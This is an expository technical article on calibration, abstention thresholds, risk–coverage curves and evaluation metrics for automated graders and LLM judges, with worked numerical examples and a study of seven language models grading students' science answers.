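# Calibration, coverage and false positives in high-stakes automated grading

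## Confidence, coverage and the errors a grader can make

An automated grader is a computer system that issues a verdict on an item, which may be a school essay, a chatbot's answer to a maths problem, a retinal photograph or the log of a coding agent's overnight work. A grader built on a large language model is usually called a "judge", and one whose verdicts serve as rewards for training another model is called a "verifier". The deployer, who runs the grader, can use a verdict as it stands, withhold it and leave the item ungraded, or pass the item on, generally to a person and sometimes to a stronger, more expensive model.

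To decide item by item whether to act on a grader's verdict, a deployer needs some sign of which verdicts are likely to be wrong. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) says that a deployer without one must either trust every verdict blindly or review them all by hand, which defeats the purpose of automating. The usual sign is a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that the grader gives as the chance that its verdict is right. The deployer picks a threshold, acts on verdicts whose confidence reaches it and abstains on the rest.

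Abstention predates language models by decades. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the field and gives two reasons for a model to abstain. The first is ambiguity, where the model cannot determine the right answer from its input, as with an essay that two experienced teachers would score differently. The second is novelty, where the item is unlike anything in the training data, such as an essay in verse for a grader tuned on prose. A grader's confidence is a better guide to ambiguity than to novelty, because it can stay high on kinds of items absent from its training data.

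In research papers, often no person actually takes over. The judge in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) searches the web when it is unsure and, if it is still unsure, flags the item for human review. According to a footnote, however, nobody reviews the flagged items, and they are left out of the automated evaluation.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence is calibrated when it agrees with accuracy, so that of the verdicts given 0.8, about 80% are right. As a formula:

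P(verdict is right | confidence = c) = c, for every c that the grader gives out.

A grader is underconfident, or conservative, if its confidences are lower than its accuracy, and overconfident if they are higher. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) shows why the confidence can matter as much as the verdict. If a patient has a 30% chance of developing lung cancer, the verdict "will not develop cancer" is probably right, but a doctor who knew about the 30% might choose a very different care plan.

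Calibration alone does not make a grader's confidences useful, though. Suppose a grader issues 1,000 verdicts, 800 of them right, and gives every one a confidence of 0.8. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidences can't help decide which verdicts to accept, because any threshold accepts either all of them or none. The grader lacks discrimination, the tendency to give right verdicts higher confidences than wrong ones. The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn right verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. AUROC is 0.5 when the ranking is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

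A grader can also rank its verdicts well but be poorly calibrated. Halving every confidence it gives doesn't change the ranking, but verdicts that are right 80% of the time now carry a confidence of 0.4. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) state as a proposition that no strictly increasing rescaling changes AUROC, so a good AUROC is no evidence that a confidence of 0.8 means the verdict is right 80% of the time.

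Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that the confidence of language models acting as judges significantly overstates their correctness. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, found a more mixed picture in eight models that had to predict human decisions on tasks such as loan applications and toxic comments. They inferred each model's belief about its own accuracy from how often it handed the decision back to a human, not from a stated number. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an inferred accuracy of 80% against an actual 78%, but only because its errors cancelled out. Its inferred accuracy ranged from 38 points too low on one set of loan applications to 27 points too high on one set of comments. A deployer who checks calibration only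 on the pooled data would miss these errors.

### Coverage and selective risk

Now give the 1,000 verdicts confidences that do discriminate, and set a threshold. Two numbers describe what happens:

coverage = trusted verdicts ÷ all verdicts

selective risk = wrong verdicts among the trusted ÷ trusted verdicts

Of grader A's 1,000 verdicts, 700 clear the threshold and 35 of those are wrong. Its coverage is 70%, its selective risk is 5%, and its trusted verdicts are 95% accurate. Grader B issues the same 1,000 verdicts with lower confidence, so only 300 clear the same threshold, all of them among A's 700. Three of the 300 are wrong, so B's coverage is 30% and its trusted verdicts are 99% accurate.

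Another measure is the share of a grader's errors that the threshold fails to catch. Both graders make the same 200 wrong verdicts, but the deployer ends up trusting 35 of them with A (17.5%) and 3 with B (1.5%). *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports this share for real judges, with the threshold at 0.9. JEV is an inexpensive judge that returns a decision and label probabilities without a written rationale. When it had to pick the better of two answers, 12–21% of its errors had a confidence of 0.9 or more, compared with 25–41% of GPT-6's. So a cheap judge can have a share close to A's, and a much bigger model can have a higher one. Because this is a share of errors and not a count, a more accurate judge could have a worse share and still leave fewer wrong verdicts in use.

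Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage. It also lowers selective risk if confidence tends to be higher for correct grades than for incorrect ones. Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve, the usual basis for comparing graders that abstain.

### Three errors with one name

"False positive" sounds precise, but it only means that the grader wrongly answered "yes", and somebody has to say what the question was. Suppose the 1,000 items are chatbot answers, 600 acceptable and 400 faulty. The grader passes 500 of the acceptable ones and 100 of the faulty ones, which makes 800 right verdicts, as before. The standard rates are:

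sensitivity = true "yes" items answered "yes" ÷ all true "yes" items

specificity = true "no" items answered "no" ÷ all true "no" items

false-positive rate = 1 − specificity

If the question is "is this answer acceptable?", sensitivity is 500/600 (83%), specificity is 300/400 (75%) and the false-positive rate is 25%. The false positives are false passes, meaning faulty answers that the grader accepted. If the question is "is this answer faulty?", the same verdicts give a sensitivity of 75%, a specificity of 83% and a false-positive rate of 17%. The false positives are then false alarms, meaning acceptable answers that the grader flagged. Estimating either pair of rates requires a set of items that both humans and the grader have marked. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses such a set to estimate them for LLM judges.

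Writers on abstention use "false positive" in another sense. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, a study of content moderation, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) treat the decision to trust the model as the "positive", so a false positive is any incorrect verdict that the system trusted, whether a false pass or a false alarm. Radharapu and colleagues write that conservative confidences may suit deployments that need low false-positive rates. They don't define the term, but they must mean it in this sense too. Their judges pick the better of two responses, so there is no pass or alarm, and they measured accuracy among the most confident verdicts.

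The distinction matters because the three errors don't rise and fall together. This happens because the items whose verdicts fall short of the threshold still have to be handled somehow. Suppose A's 35 wrongly trusted verdicts are 20 false passes and 15 false alarms, and B's 3 are 2 false passes and 1 false alarm. Suppose also that A's trusted verdicts correctly stop 250 of the faulty answers, and B's correctly stop 99.

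| | Every verdict trusted | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly trusted verdicts | 200 | 35 | 3 |
| The rest go to perfect reviewers: false passes | 100 | 20 | 2 |
| The rest go to perfect reviewers: false alarms | 100 | 15 | 1 |
| The rest go through unreviewed: faulty answers let through | 100 | 150 | 301 |
| The rest go through unreviewed: false alarms | 100 | 15 | 1 |

When reviewers back up the grader, caution lowers every error count. Without reviewers, if unclear answers pass by default, moving from A to B cuts wrongly trusted verdicts from 35 to 3 and false alarms from 15 to 1, but doubles the number of faulty answers that reach users. If unclear answers are blocked by default, B lets through only 2 faulty answers but blocks 402 acceptable ones. The claim that a cautious grader "reduces false positives" can therefore be true or false of the same system, depending on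 which errors are counted and what happens to unclear answers.

### What an error costs against a review

Let E be the cost of acting on a wrong verdict and R the cost of a review, and assume for now that reviewers make no mistakes. Over the 1,000 items, A costs 35E + 300R and B costs 3E + 700R. B avoids 32 errors but requires 400 more reviews, so it is cheaper only when 32E exceeds 400R, or when an error costs more than 12.5 times as much as a review. If a review takes £4 of a teacher's time, B is cheaper when a wrong grade costs more than £50.

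When E is below about 1.8R, trusting all 1,000 verdicts is better than using either grader. When E is above 100R, even B's three errors outweigh the 300 reviews saved by accepting its verdicts, so it is best to review everything. The best option therefore depends on the ratio of E to R rather than on high stakes alone.

The general rule comes from looking at one verdict. If its chance of being right is p, acting on it costs (1 − p)E on average and reviewing it costs R. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p)E < R, which rearranges to:

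p > 1 − R/E

At E = 12.5R, the threshold is 0.92. This fits the comparison above, because the 400 verdicts that clear the threshold with A but not with B contain 32 errors, so exactly 92% of them are correct.

This is Chow's rule, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow. The usual reference is his 1970 paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, which set out the optimum rule for rejecting items and a general relation between errors and rejections. According to *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), part of that relation is that the slope of the error–reject curve equals the rejection threshold, which here is the highest chance of error that the deployer will accept. Going from A to B removes 32 errors for 400 rejections, an average slope of 0.08, which equals R/E when E is 12.5R.

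*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same arithmetic for scoring language models' exams. It recommends telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. For t = 0.92 the penalty is 11.5 points. Compared with a right answer, a mistake then loses the model 12.5 points and an abstention loses it 1, the same ratio as E to R.

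Two of the assumptions are easy to relax. If reviewers err at a rate e, and their errors cost the same as the grader's, a review costs R + eE and the threshold drops to 1 − e − R/E. Reviewers who are wrong 5% of the time lower it from 0.92 to 0.87, because there is less to gain from asking them. If a false pass costs more than a false alarm, each kind of verdict needs its own threshold. With a false pass at 50R and a false alarm at 5R, the deployer should require 0.98 confidence before acting on a "pass" and only 0.80 before acting on a "fail".

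Fewer papers give actual costs than give the algebra. Bachar and colleagues estimate the cost of a review from moderators' hourly pay and the cost of an error from the customers a business would lose, which gives a ratio R/E of about 0.64. Chow's rule would then put the threshold at 0.36, so a person would see only verdicts that are more likely wrong than right, but their search found a threshold near 0.5. Oddly, their cost formula adds the cost of each error trusted and also subtracts the cost of each error caught, so errors count double. With calibrated scores, that would raise the threshold to 0.68.

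The harm to a wrongly failed pupil and the value of an examiner's time often can't be measured in the same unit. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) study two approaches that avoid this comparison. One fixes the highest tolerable selective risk and maximizes coverage, and the other fixes coverage and minimizes selective risk. They prove that both lead to the same kind of strategy as the cost-based version, which is to accept a prediction when its expected loss is below some cutoff. This only requires confidence scores that rank items correctly. The deployer can find the cutoff using items with known answers, and methods like the one in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* give it a statistical guarantee.

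### When the confidence is off

Chow's rule treats the confidence as a probability and compares it with a threshold computed from costs, so the confidence has to be calibrated and not just correctly ranked. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that 1 − R/E is the unique cost-minimising threshold when the confidence is calibrated. They also prove that a constant bias in the confidence raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias in either direction raises it further.

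Confidence that is too low leads to unnecessary reviews. Suppose E is 12.5R, which makes the correct threshold 0.92, and every confidence is 0.05 too low. A deployer who applies that threshold is in effect requiring 0.97, as if E were about 33R, and so reviews some grades that aren't worth reviewing. Radharapu and colleagues call conservative behaviour highly desirable where false positives are costly, as in medicine, law or finance. That can be right when the deployer's threshold is too low for the stakes or was chosen by habit. But if the threshold already reflects the stakes, a conservative grader adds more caution than they justify. It is better to build caution into the threshold, where people can see it and argue about it.

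However, the rule only needs the confidence to fall on the correct side of the threshold, not to be perfectly calibrated. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a rejection cost of 0.2, and so a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Errors that leave the confidence on the correct side don't affect the decision, but they can when the costs change and the threshold moves.

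A constant bias is easy to correct by shifting the threshold by the same amount. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, consider errors that differ by class. If a grader overstates its confidence in passes and understates it in fails, no single threshold gives the best trade-off, so they propose one for each class. On optical and radar images of English farmland, sorted into five classes such as potatoes and bare soil, their rule was more accurate than Chow's single-threshold rule at the same rate of rejection. However, they tuned both rules on the test data, which favours the rule with more thresholds, so their mathematical argument supports their rule better than the experiment does.

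The bias also changes from task to task. Afrin and Shihab applied corrections fitted on one kind of task to another, across thirteen judges and eight kinds of task, from school maths to summaries. A standard correction from the old task did harm at a rate of 0.34. A simpler one fitted on just 16 labelled items from the new task reduced that rate to 0.09. Most of the judges were small open models, with only 40 items per task, so the exact rates may not hold for the strongest systems. They also show that, for a model of any size, a method with answers only for the old task cannot guarantee calibration on the new one without further assumptions.

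### Rare faults

One difference between tasks is big enough to ruin a good grader by itself, and that is the base rate, meaning how common the condition is among the items. Take 100,000 items of which 100 are bad, and a grader that flags bad ones with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% (false alarms, in this case). It catches 90 of the 100. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 good items, which makes 999 false alarms. Of its 1,089 alarms, 8% are real. In general, with sensitivity s, false-positive rate f and base rate b:

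share of alarms that are real = s·b ÷ (s·b + f·(1 − b))

When b is tiny, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on f. A stricter setting with a sensitivity of only 60% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% gives 60 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so about 38% are real. It misses 30 more bad items but raises roughly 900 fewer false alarms, so it is better only if a miss does less harm than about 30 false alarms. That may be true for spam, but it's much harder to believe for a tumour. Overall accuracy is no guide here, because a grader that never flags anything is right on 99.9% of items, compared with 99.0% for the first setting.

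A change in the base rate also breaks calibration. On a test set with equal numbers of good and bad items, 99% of the first setting's alarms would be right, so a confidence of 0.99 on each would be perfectly calibrated and above the threshold of 0.92. If the deployer keeps that confidence for the 100,000 items, every alarm still clears the threshold, but eleven out of twelve are false.

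## How graders that abstain are evaluated

To evaluate a grader that abstains, researchers have to check its confidences as well as its verdicts. Some metrics measure calibration, some measure how well the confidences separate right verdicts from wrong ones, and several combine both with the grader's accuracy. These metrics can rank two graders differently, so it helps to work through them on a small example by hand.

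### Expected calibration error

Nobody can check calibration one verdict at a time, because a verdict with a confidence of 0.8 turns out either right or wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) gets round this by sorting verdicts into bins of similar confidence, often ten bins of width 0.1, and comparing each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of verdicts in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

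Suppose grader C issues ten verdicts, seven right and three wrong.

| Bin | Confidences of right verdicts | Confidences of wrong verdicts | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | 0.99, 0.97, 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 0.86, 0.84 | none | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

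The top bin holds four of the ten verdicts, so it adds 0.4 × 0.21 = 0.084. The other bins add 0.030, 0.050 and 0.030, which makes an ECE of 0.194.

ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so all four of C's gaps add to the total, even though C is underconfident in the 0.8–0.9 bin and overconfident in the rest. A grader whose confidences are all 0.05 too low gets the same ECE as one whose confidences are all 0.05 too high, so ECE can't show whether a grader is cautious.

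ECE also depends on the bins. With bins of width 0.2, C's ECE drops to 0.134, because the underconfident verdicts around 0.85 partly cancel the overconfident ones around 0.96. With a separate bin for every verdict, it rises to 0.332. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, complain that the choice of bins is arbitrary enough for an analyst to fudge the results, on purpose or not. They also prove, for a version of ECE that weights bins by their width, that if the bins keep shrinking and each holds only a few verdicts, the expected error stays above zero even for a perfectly calibrated grader. This is because a bin with a single verdict at 0.7, for example, has a gap of 0.3 if the verdict is right and 0.7 if it is wrong, however well calibrated the grader is.

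ECE has a worse problem for a deployer who wants a grader to abstain, because it can favor a grader that can't support abstention. Suppose a flat grader issues the same ten verdicts as C but gives each a confidence of 0.7, its average accuracy. All ten fall in one bin where confidence equals accuracy, so its ECE is 0, much better than C's. But the flat grader can't support abstention because it has only one confidence, as explained earlier, whereas C's seven most confident verdicts include only one error.

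### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, where a right verdict counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. C's right verdict at 0.99 confidence adds only 0.0001 to its total, while its error at 0.95 adds 0.9025, which is 43% of the total for all ten verdicts. C's average is 0.208. For the flat grader, each right verdict adds 0.09 and each wrong one adds 0.49, and the average is 0.210. The two graders are nearly tied, although only C's confidences can support abstention.

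The tie occurs because the score mixes calibration with discrimination, and C loses on calibration roughly what it gains on discrimination. The score can even favour the useless flat grader. If a grader gave 0.4 to its seven right verdicts and 0.3 to its three wrong ones, a threshold of 0.35 would catch every error, but its Brier score would be 0.279, much worse than the flat grader's. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object to the Brier score as a measure of abstention for this reason.

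Unlike ECE, the Brier score doesn't reward a grader for giving every verdict the same confidence. If a grader's confidences equal the true chance that each verdict is right, and those chances differ between verdicts, its expected score is better than that of a grader that does this with the same accuracy.

### The Kuiper statistic

The Kuiper statistic measures calibration alone, again without bins. Sort the n verdicts from the lowest confidence to the highest and keep a running total of the difference between outcome and confidence:

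T(k) = (1/n) × sum of (outcome − confidence) over the k least confident verdicts

Kuiper = highest T − lowest T, with T(0) = 0

For grader C, the total starts at 0 and reaches its lowest point after the eighth verdict, the error at 0.95. The first eight confidences add up to 6.38, but only five of those verdicts are right. Dividing the shortfall of 1.38 by ten gives a Kuiper statistic of 0.138. As Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues explain, the statistic always equals the largest total miscalibration over any unbroken stretch of confidences.

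*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that a measure with no arbitrary settings has advantages for checking regulatory compliance. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) rejects ECE in favour of Kuiper because ECE needs far denser data to be as trustworthy.

Kuiper is noisy, but the noise shrinks predictably as the number of verdicts, n, grows. The theorems of Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues imply that in large samples a perfectly calibrated grader's Kuiper value averages at most about 0.8/√n, which is 0.08 for 100 verdicts and 0.008 for 10,000. With ten verdicts, chance alone can easily produce C's 0.138, so that value is no evidence that C is miscalibrated.

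Radharapu and colleagues use the Kuiper statistic as their main measure for judges. They multiply each term by the verdict's confidence, because deployers keep the confident verdicts and pass the rest on. This adjustment is modest if confidences range from 0.5 to 1, since the most confident verdicts then count at most twice as much as the least confident. With or without the weighting, a confidence range that holds 2% of the verdicts can contribute at most 0.02 to the statistic, however wrong its confidences are. The same limit applies to ECE. A deployer who plans to trust only a small, very confident group therefore has to check the errors in that group directly.

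### Building a risk–coverage curve

The risk–coverage curve shows those errors at every threshold. To draw it for grader C, we start with a threshold so high that no verdict clears it, then lower it to admit one verdict at a time.

| Threshold | Verdict it adds | Coverage | Selective risk | Trusted errors as a share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.97 | right | 20% | 0% | 0% |
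| 0.95 | wrong | 30% | 33% | 10% |
| 0.93 | right | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| 0.86 | right | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.84 | right | 60% | 17% | 10% |
| 0.76 | right | 70% | 14% | 10% |
| 0.74 | wrong | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| 0.66 | right | 90% | 22% | 20% |
| 0.64 | wrong | 100% | 30% | 30% |

The curve ends at the grader's overall error rate of 30%, but it doesn't rise steadily. Raising the threshold from 0.76 to 0.95 cuts coverage from 70% to 30% and more than doubles the risk, because it removes four correct verdicts but keeps the wrong one at 0.95. The left end of any such curve is also the noisiest, because it is calculated from the fewest verdicts.

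### Why caution alone doesn't improve the curve

Squaring each of C's confidences lowers 0.99 to 0.98, 0.76 to 0.58 and 0.64 to 0.41. This makes C more cautious. It also makes C better calibrated on average, because its mean confidence falls from 0.83 to 0.71, close to its accuracy of 0.70.

With a threshold of 0.7, squaring the confidences lowers C's coverage from 80% of the items to 60% and its risk from 25% to 17%. Both points are already in the table, because squaring has the same effect as raising the threshold. The deployer could have had the lower risk from the original confidences by raising the threshold to 0.84, and can get the old result back from the squared ones by lowering it to 0.5. With a threshold of 0.8, squaring lowers coverage from 60% to 40% and raises risk from 17% to 25%, so both get worse.

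Rescaling a grader's confidences doesn't change its risk-coverage curve if their order stays the same. The most confident 30% of verdicts, for example, are the same verdicts as before, so the risk at 30% coverage is the same, and this is true at every coverage. If the grader lowers its confidences in this way while the threshold stays fixed, it may abstain more often, but it only moves to a different point on the same curve. The curve can improve only if the verdicts become more accurate or the confidences rank them better.

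A fair test of how well graders A and B separate their right verdicts from their wrong ones compares them at equal coverage. B's lower risk at the same threshold doesn't show that B does this better, because B's confidences could be A's on a lower scale. In that case, A would match B's 30% coverage and 1% risk at a higher threshold.

The argument assumes that all verdicts are rescaled in the same way. Correcting essays and maths answers separately can reorder the pooled verdicts, for better or worse. The argument also assumes that different confidences stay different. If C's confidences were rounded to one decimal place, its first three verdicts would tie. One of those is wrong, so no threshold could then isolate the error-free 20%.

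### Averages over the whole curve

A benchmark that compares dozens of graders needs a number for each, and researchers have proposed several ways to get one from the curve.

| Summary | Question it answers | What the user must choose |
|---|---|---|
| AURC | How high is selective risk, averaged over all coverages? | nothing |
| AUGRC | What share of all items are trusted errors, averaged over all coverages? | nothing |
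| Coverage at fixed risk | How many items can the grader handle within a set error rate? | the highest tolerable risk |
| Penalty score | What are the grader's verdicts worth if mistakes lose points? | the penalty |
| TH-Score | How many verdicts have extreme confidence, and how accurate are they? | what counts as extreme |

AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve, is the most common. For grader C it is the average of the selective-risk column, 0.187. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, show that AURC is really an error rate in which each error has a weight:

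weight = −ln(1 − G)

Here G is the share of verdicts whose confidence is no higher than the error's. The weights average 1 over all items. An error in the middle of the confidence ranking gets a weight of 0.69, one at the edge of the top tenth gets 2.3, and one at the edge of the top hundredth gets 4.6. For grader C, the single error at 0.95 accounts for about three quarters of the AURC.

Traub and colleagues regard these weights as a flaw. Selective risk, they say, suits a patient who wants to know how likely an accepted diagnosis is to be wrong, but it only describes verdicts that have passed the threshold, so averaging it over thresholds makes little sense. The same error counts as 33% when C trusts three verdicts and as 14% when C trusts seven. They propose averaging the last column of the table instead, which always divides by the total number of items. The result is AUGRC, the area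 under the generalized risk–coverage curve, or the average risk of an undetected failure. It runs from 0 to 0.5, and it depends only on accuracy a and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

C's AUROC is 0.71, and the formula gives 0.105. With C's accuracy, a perfect ranking would score 0.045 and a random one 0.15. Averaging the column gives 0.12 rather than 0.105 because the formula treats the curve as continuous.

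Their main objection is that AURC can improve when the grader gets worse. For example, suppose a grader D has the same accuracy as C, but its errors are in places 5, 7 and 8 of its ranking instead of 3, 8 and 10. D has a lower AUROC than C, 0.67 against 0.71, but a better AURC, 0.166 against 0.187. C has the better AUGRC, 0.12 against 0.13. Traub and colleagues found a real case when comparing two confidence methods on a standard set of small photographs. One method had higher accuracy and better ranking but a worse AURC, because a few of its 446 errors had very high confidence. Across six image datasets and 13 confidence methods, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the datasets.

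AURC may be right about C and D, though. D's four most confident verdicts are all right, while C's include an error. A deployer who plans to trust only the most confident 40% of verdicts should prefer D, and one who plans to trust 70% should prefer C. The objection depends on judging rankings by AUROC, which treats all parts of a ranking alike, and a high-stakes deployer has reason to doubt that standard. The objection is stronger when the answer key is unreliable. In the photograph example, the confident errors were on images that were highly ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC gave the most weight to what may have been mistakes in the key. The same could happen with an essay grader when the key consists of human marks.

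Neither average is a good guide to the part of the curve where risk is very low. Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers*, studied systems that answer questions about images and can decline to answer. They trained one system's abstention component on data held back from its answering model, and another's on the same data as the answering model. The AURCs were nearly equal (10.2% and 10.5%), and so were the shares of questions the systems could answer at a risk of 10% (55.7% and 56.1%). But at a risk of 1%, or one error per hundred answers, the system with held-back data could answer 15.8% of questions, more than twice the other's 6.5%.

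AUGRC is even less sensitive below 10% coverage. Trusted errors can't be a larger share of all items than trusted verdicts are, so this part of the curve can add at most 0.005 to the total. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for applications where some coverages or risks are known to be irrelevant.

A grader with a low average risk can also have a high risk at the coverage a deployer wants. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) had six language models check scientific claims against evidence. All six had an AURC of about 0.22, but at 80% coverage about half of their verdicts were wrong. The reported AURCs may also be too low. In one control experiment every answer was wrong, so the selective risk was 100% at every coverage and the AURC should have been 1. The paper gives 0.83 and 0.84, perhaps because the area starts at the lowest coverage that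 the thresholds produced. AURCs from different papers may not be comparable if the papers treat the low-coverage end of the curve differently.

### Measures for a known risk or cost

A deployer who already knows the highest tolerable risk can use the coverage at that risk, which is the largest share of items the grader can handle without exceeding it. This is the most direct measure of how much work the grader will save, but it can be unstable in small samples. Grader C, for example, has 70% coverage at a risk of 15% but only 20% at a risk of 14%. The coverage figure is also too optimistic if researchers choose the threshold on the same items they use to calculate it. Dancette and colleagues note that a threshold chosen for a given risk on one dataset doesn't reliably keep to that risk on another.

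They therefore also use a penalty score, under the name "effective reliability". In its simplest form, it uses the same points as the exam scoring described earlier, with a penalty of c for a wrong answer, and averages them over all items. They choose the threshold that maximizes the score on a validation set and then apply it to the test set. For the 1,000 verdicts of graders A and B:

A = (665 − 35c) ÷ 1,000

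B = (297 − 3c) ÷ 1,000

A scores higher when the penalty for a wrong verdict is small, and B scores higher once that penalty exceeds the credit for 11.5 right ones. This matches the earlier break-even point of 12.5 reviews per error. Above a penalty of 19, A scores below zero, so the deployer would do better to withhold every verdict than to use A at this threshold.

The penalty for mistakes can change which system scores higher. Of the two image-question systems, the shared-data system scores slightly higher with a penalty of 1 (56.1 out of 100, against 55.4), but the held-back-data system scores much higher with a penalty of 100 (8.7 against 2.4). The score's usefulness therefore depends on how well the penalty reflects how serious a mistake is. Publishing scores for several penalties lets readers use their own estimate.

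Tian and colleagues designed the TH-Score for language-model judges because, in their view, ECE neglects the very confident verdicts that people act on. It counts only verdicts whose confidence is within a margin ε of 0 or 1, normally 0.1:

TH-Score = (e^(accuracy − 0.5) − 1) × percentage of verdicts within the margin

Accuracy is measured only on the counted verdicts. The choice of margin greatly affects both how many verdicts are counted and how accurate they are. For GPT-4.1 on 350 pairs of answers, 1% of verdicts are counted at a margin of 0.05, and all of them are right. At a margin of 0.10, 38% are counted, with 83% accuracy, and at 0.15, 74% are counted, with 69% accuracy.

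The formula is a poor fit for high stakes because it weights coverage much more heavily than accuracy. If A and B both use a threshold of 0.9 and give no confidences below 0.1, A scores 39.8 and B 19.0. Going from 95% to 99% accuracy removes four fifths of the errors among trusted verdicts but raises the first factor by only 11%, and no setting lets a deployer increase the penalty for errors. As printed, the formula also lowers the score for a wrong verdict with a confidence of 0.05, even though a deployer would want that low confidence as a warning. The scores in the paper are about half of what the formula gives, and two of its tables attach the same scores to different models, so the scores are safer to use as an illustration than as a ranking.

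### Seven language models grade science answers

*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration and coverage on students' work. The graders were seven openly available language models, three small (4 to 20 billion parameters) and four large (70 to 120 billion). Each grader received a question, a student's response and one item from the marking scheme, and decided whether the response satisfied that item. The three datasets were RiceChem, with 8,392 long chemistry answers; SciEntsBank, with 10,804 short science answers; and Beetle, with 3,559 electronics answers averaging about ten words.

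The researchers compared three ways of measuring a model's confidence. For self-reported confidence, the model rates its certainty from 1 to 10, and the researchers rescale the rating to between 0 and 1. For self-consistency, the model grades the response five times, and the confidence is the share of runs that agree with the majority. For token probability, the confidence is the probability the model assigns to its "yes" or "no" verdict. The results below are averages over the three small and the four large models.

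| Dataset and method | ECE, small / large | AUROC, small / large | Coverage at 10% risk, small / large |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem, self-reported | 0.162 / 0.150 | 0.593 / 0.612 | 0.5% / 3.8% |
| RiceChem, self-consistency | 0.229 / 0.218 | 0.575 / 0.563 | 0% / 0% |
| RiceChem, token probability | 0.212 / 0.250 | 0.565 / 0.644 | 0.6% / 0% |
| SciEntsBank, self-reported | 0.208 / 0.121 | 0.588 / 0.639 | 9.4% / 31.0% |
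| SciEntsBank, self-consistency | 0.227 / 0.198 | 0.561 / 0.550 | 0.3% / 0.4% |
| SciEntsBank, token probability | 0.215 / 0.215 | 0.577 / 0.657 | 8.7% / 19.8% |
| Beetle, self-reported | 0.221 / 0.156 | 0.570 / 0.635 | 3.4% / 16.6% |
| Beetle, self-consistency | 0.264 / 0.249 | 0.571 / 0.539 | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Beetle, token probability | 0.251 / 0.262 | 0.557 / 0.618 | 0.1% / 1.2% |

Self-reported confidence had the lowest ECE in all six combinations of dataset and model size. Its ECE averaged 0.166, compared with 0.235 for token probability and 0.229 for self-consistency, which costs five times as much to run. Larger models were more accurate but not always better calibrated. With token probability, their ECE was higher than the small models' on RiceChem and Beetle. Varying how much GPT-OSS-120B, the best-calibrated model, reasoned before its verdict changed its ECE by at most 0.009.

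Asking a model how sure it was worked better than more elaborate methods, and the lowest ECEs were tolerable. But few verdicts could be accepted automatically. At a risk of 10%, the deployer could accept at most 31% of SciEntsBank verdicts. At a risk of 5%, the highest coverage for any model was 19.5%.

The reason is weak discrimination. The average AUROCs lie between 0.54 and 0.66, not far above the 0.5 of a random ranking. On SciEntsBank, for example, the large models with self-reported confidence were right 78% of the time, or 3.6 right verdicts for every wrong one. A risk of 10% requires nine right verdicts for every wrong one, so the threshold has to let through right verdicts at 2.5 times the rate of wrong ones. When the confidences of right and wrong verdicts overlap heavily, only a very high threshold can do that, and few verdicts clear it. As a rough guide, if the two sets of confidences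 followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.64 would allow about 12% coverage at this accuracy and risk, and an AUROC of 0.90 would allow about 80%. The measured coverage of 31% is higher than the bell curves predict, so these models' most confident verdicts were more reliable than their AUROC suggests.

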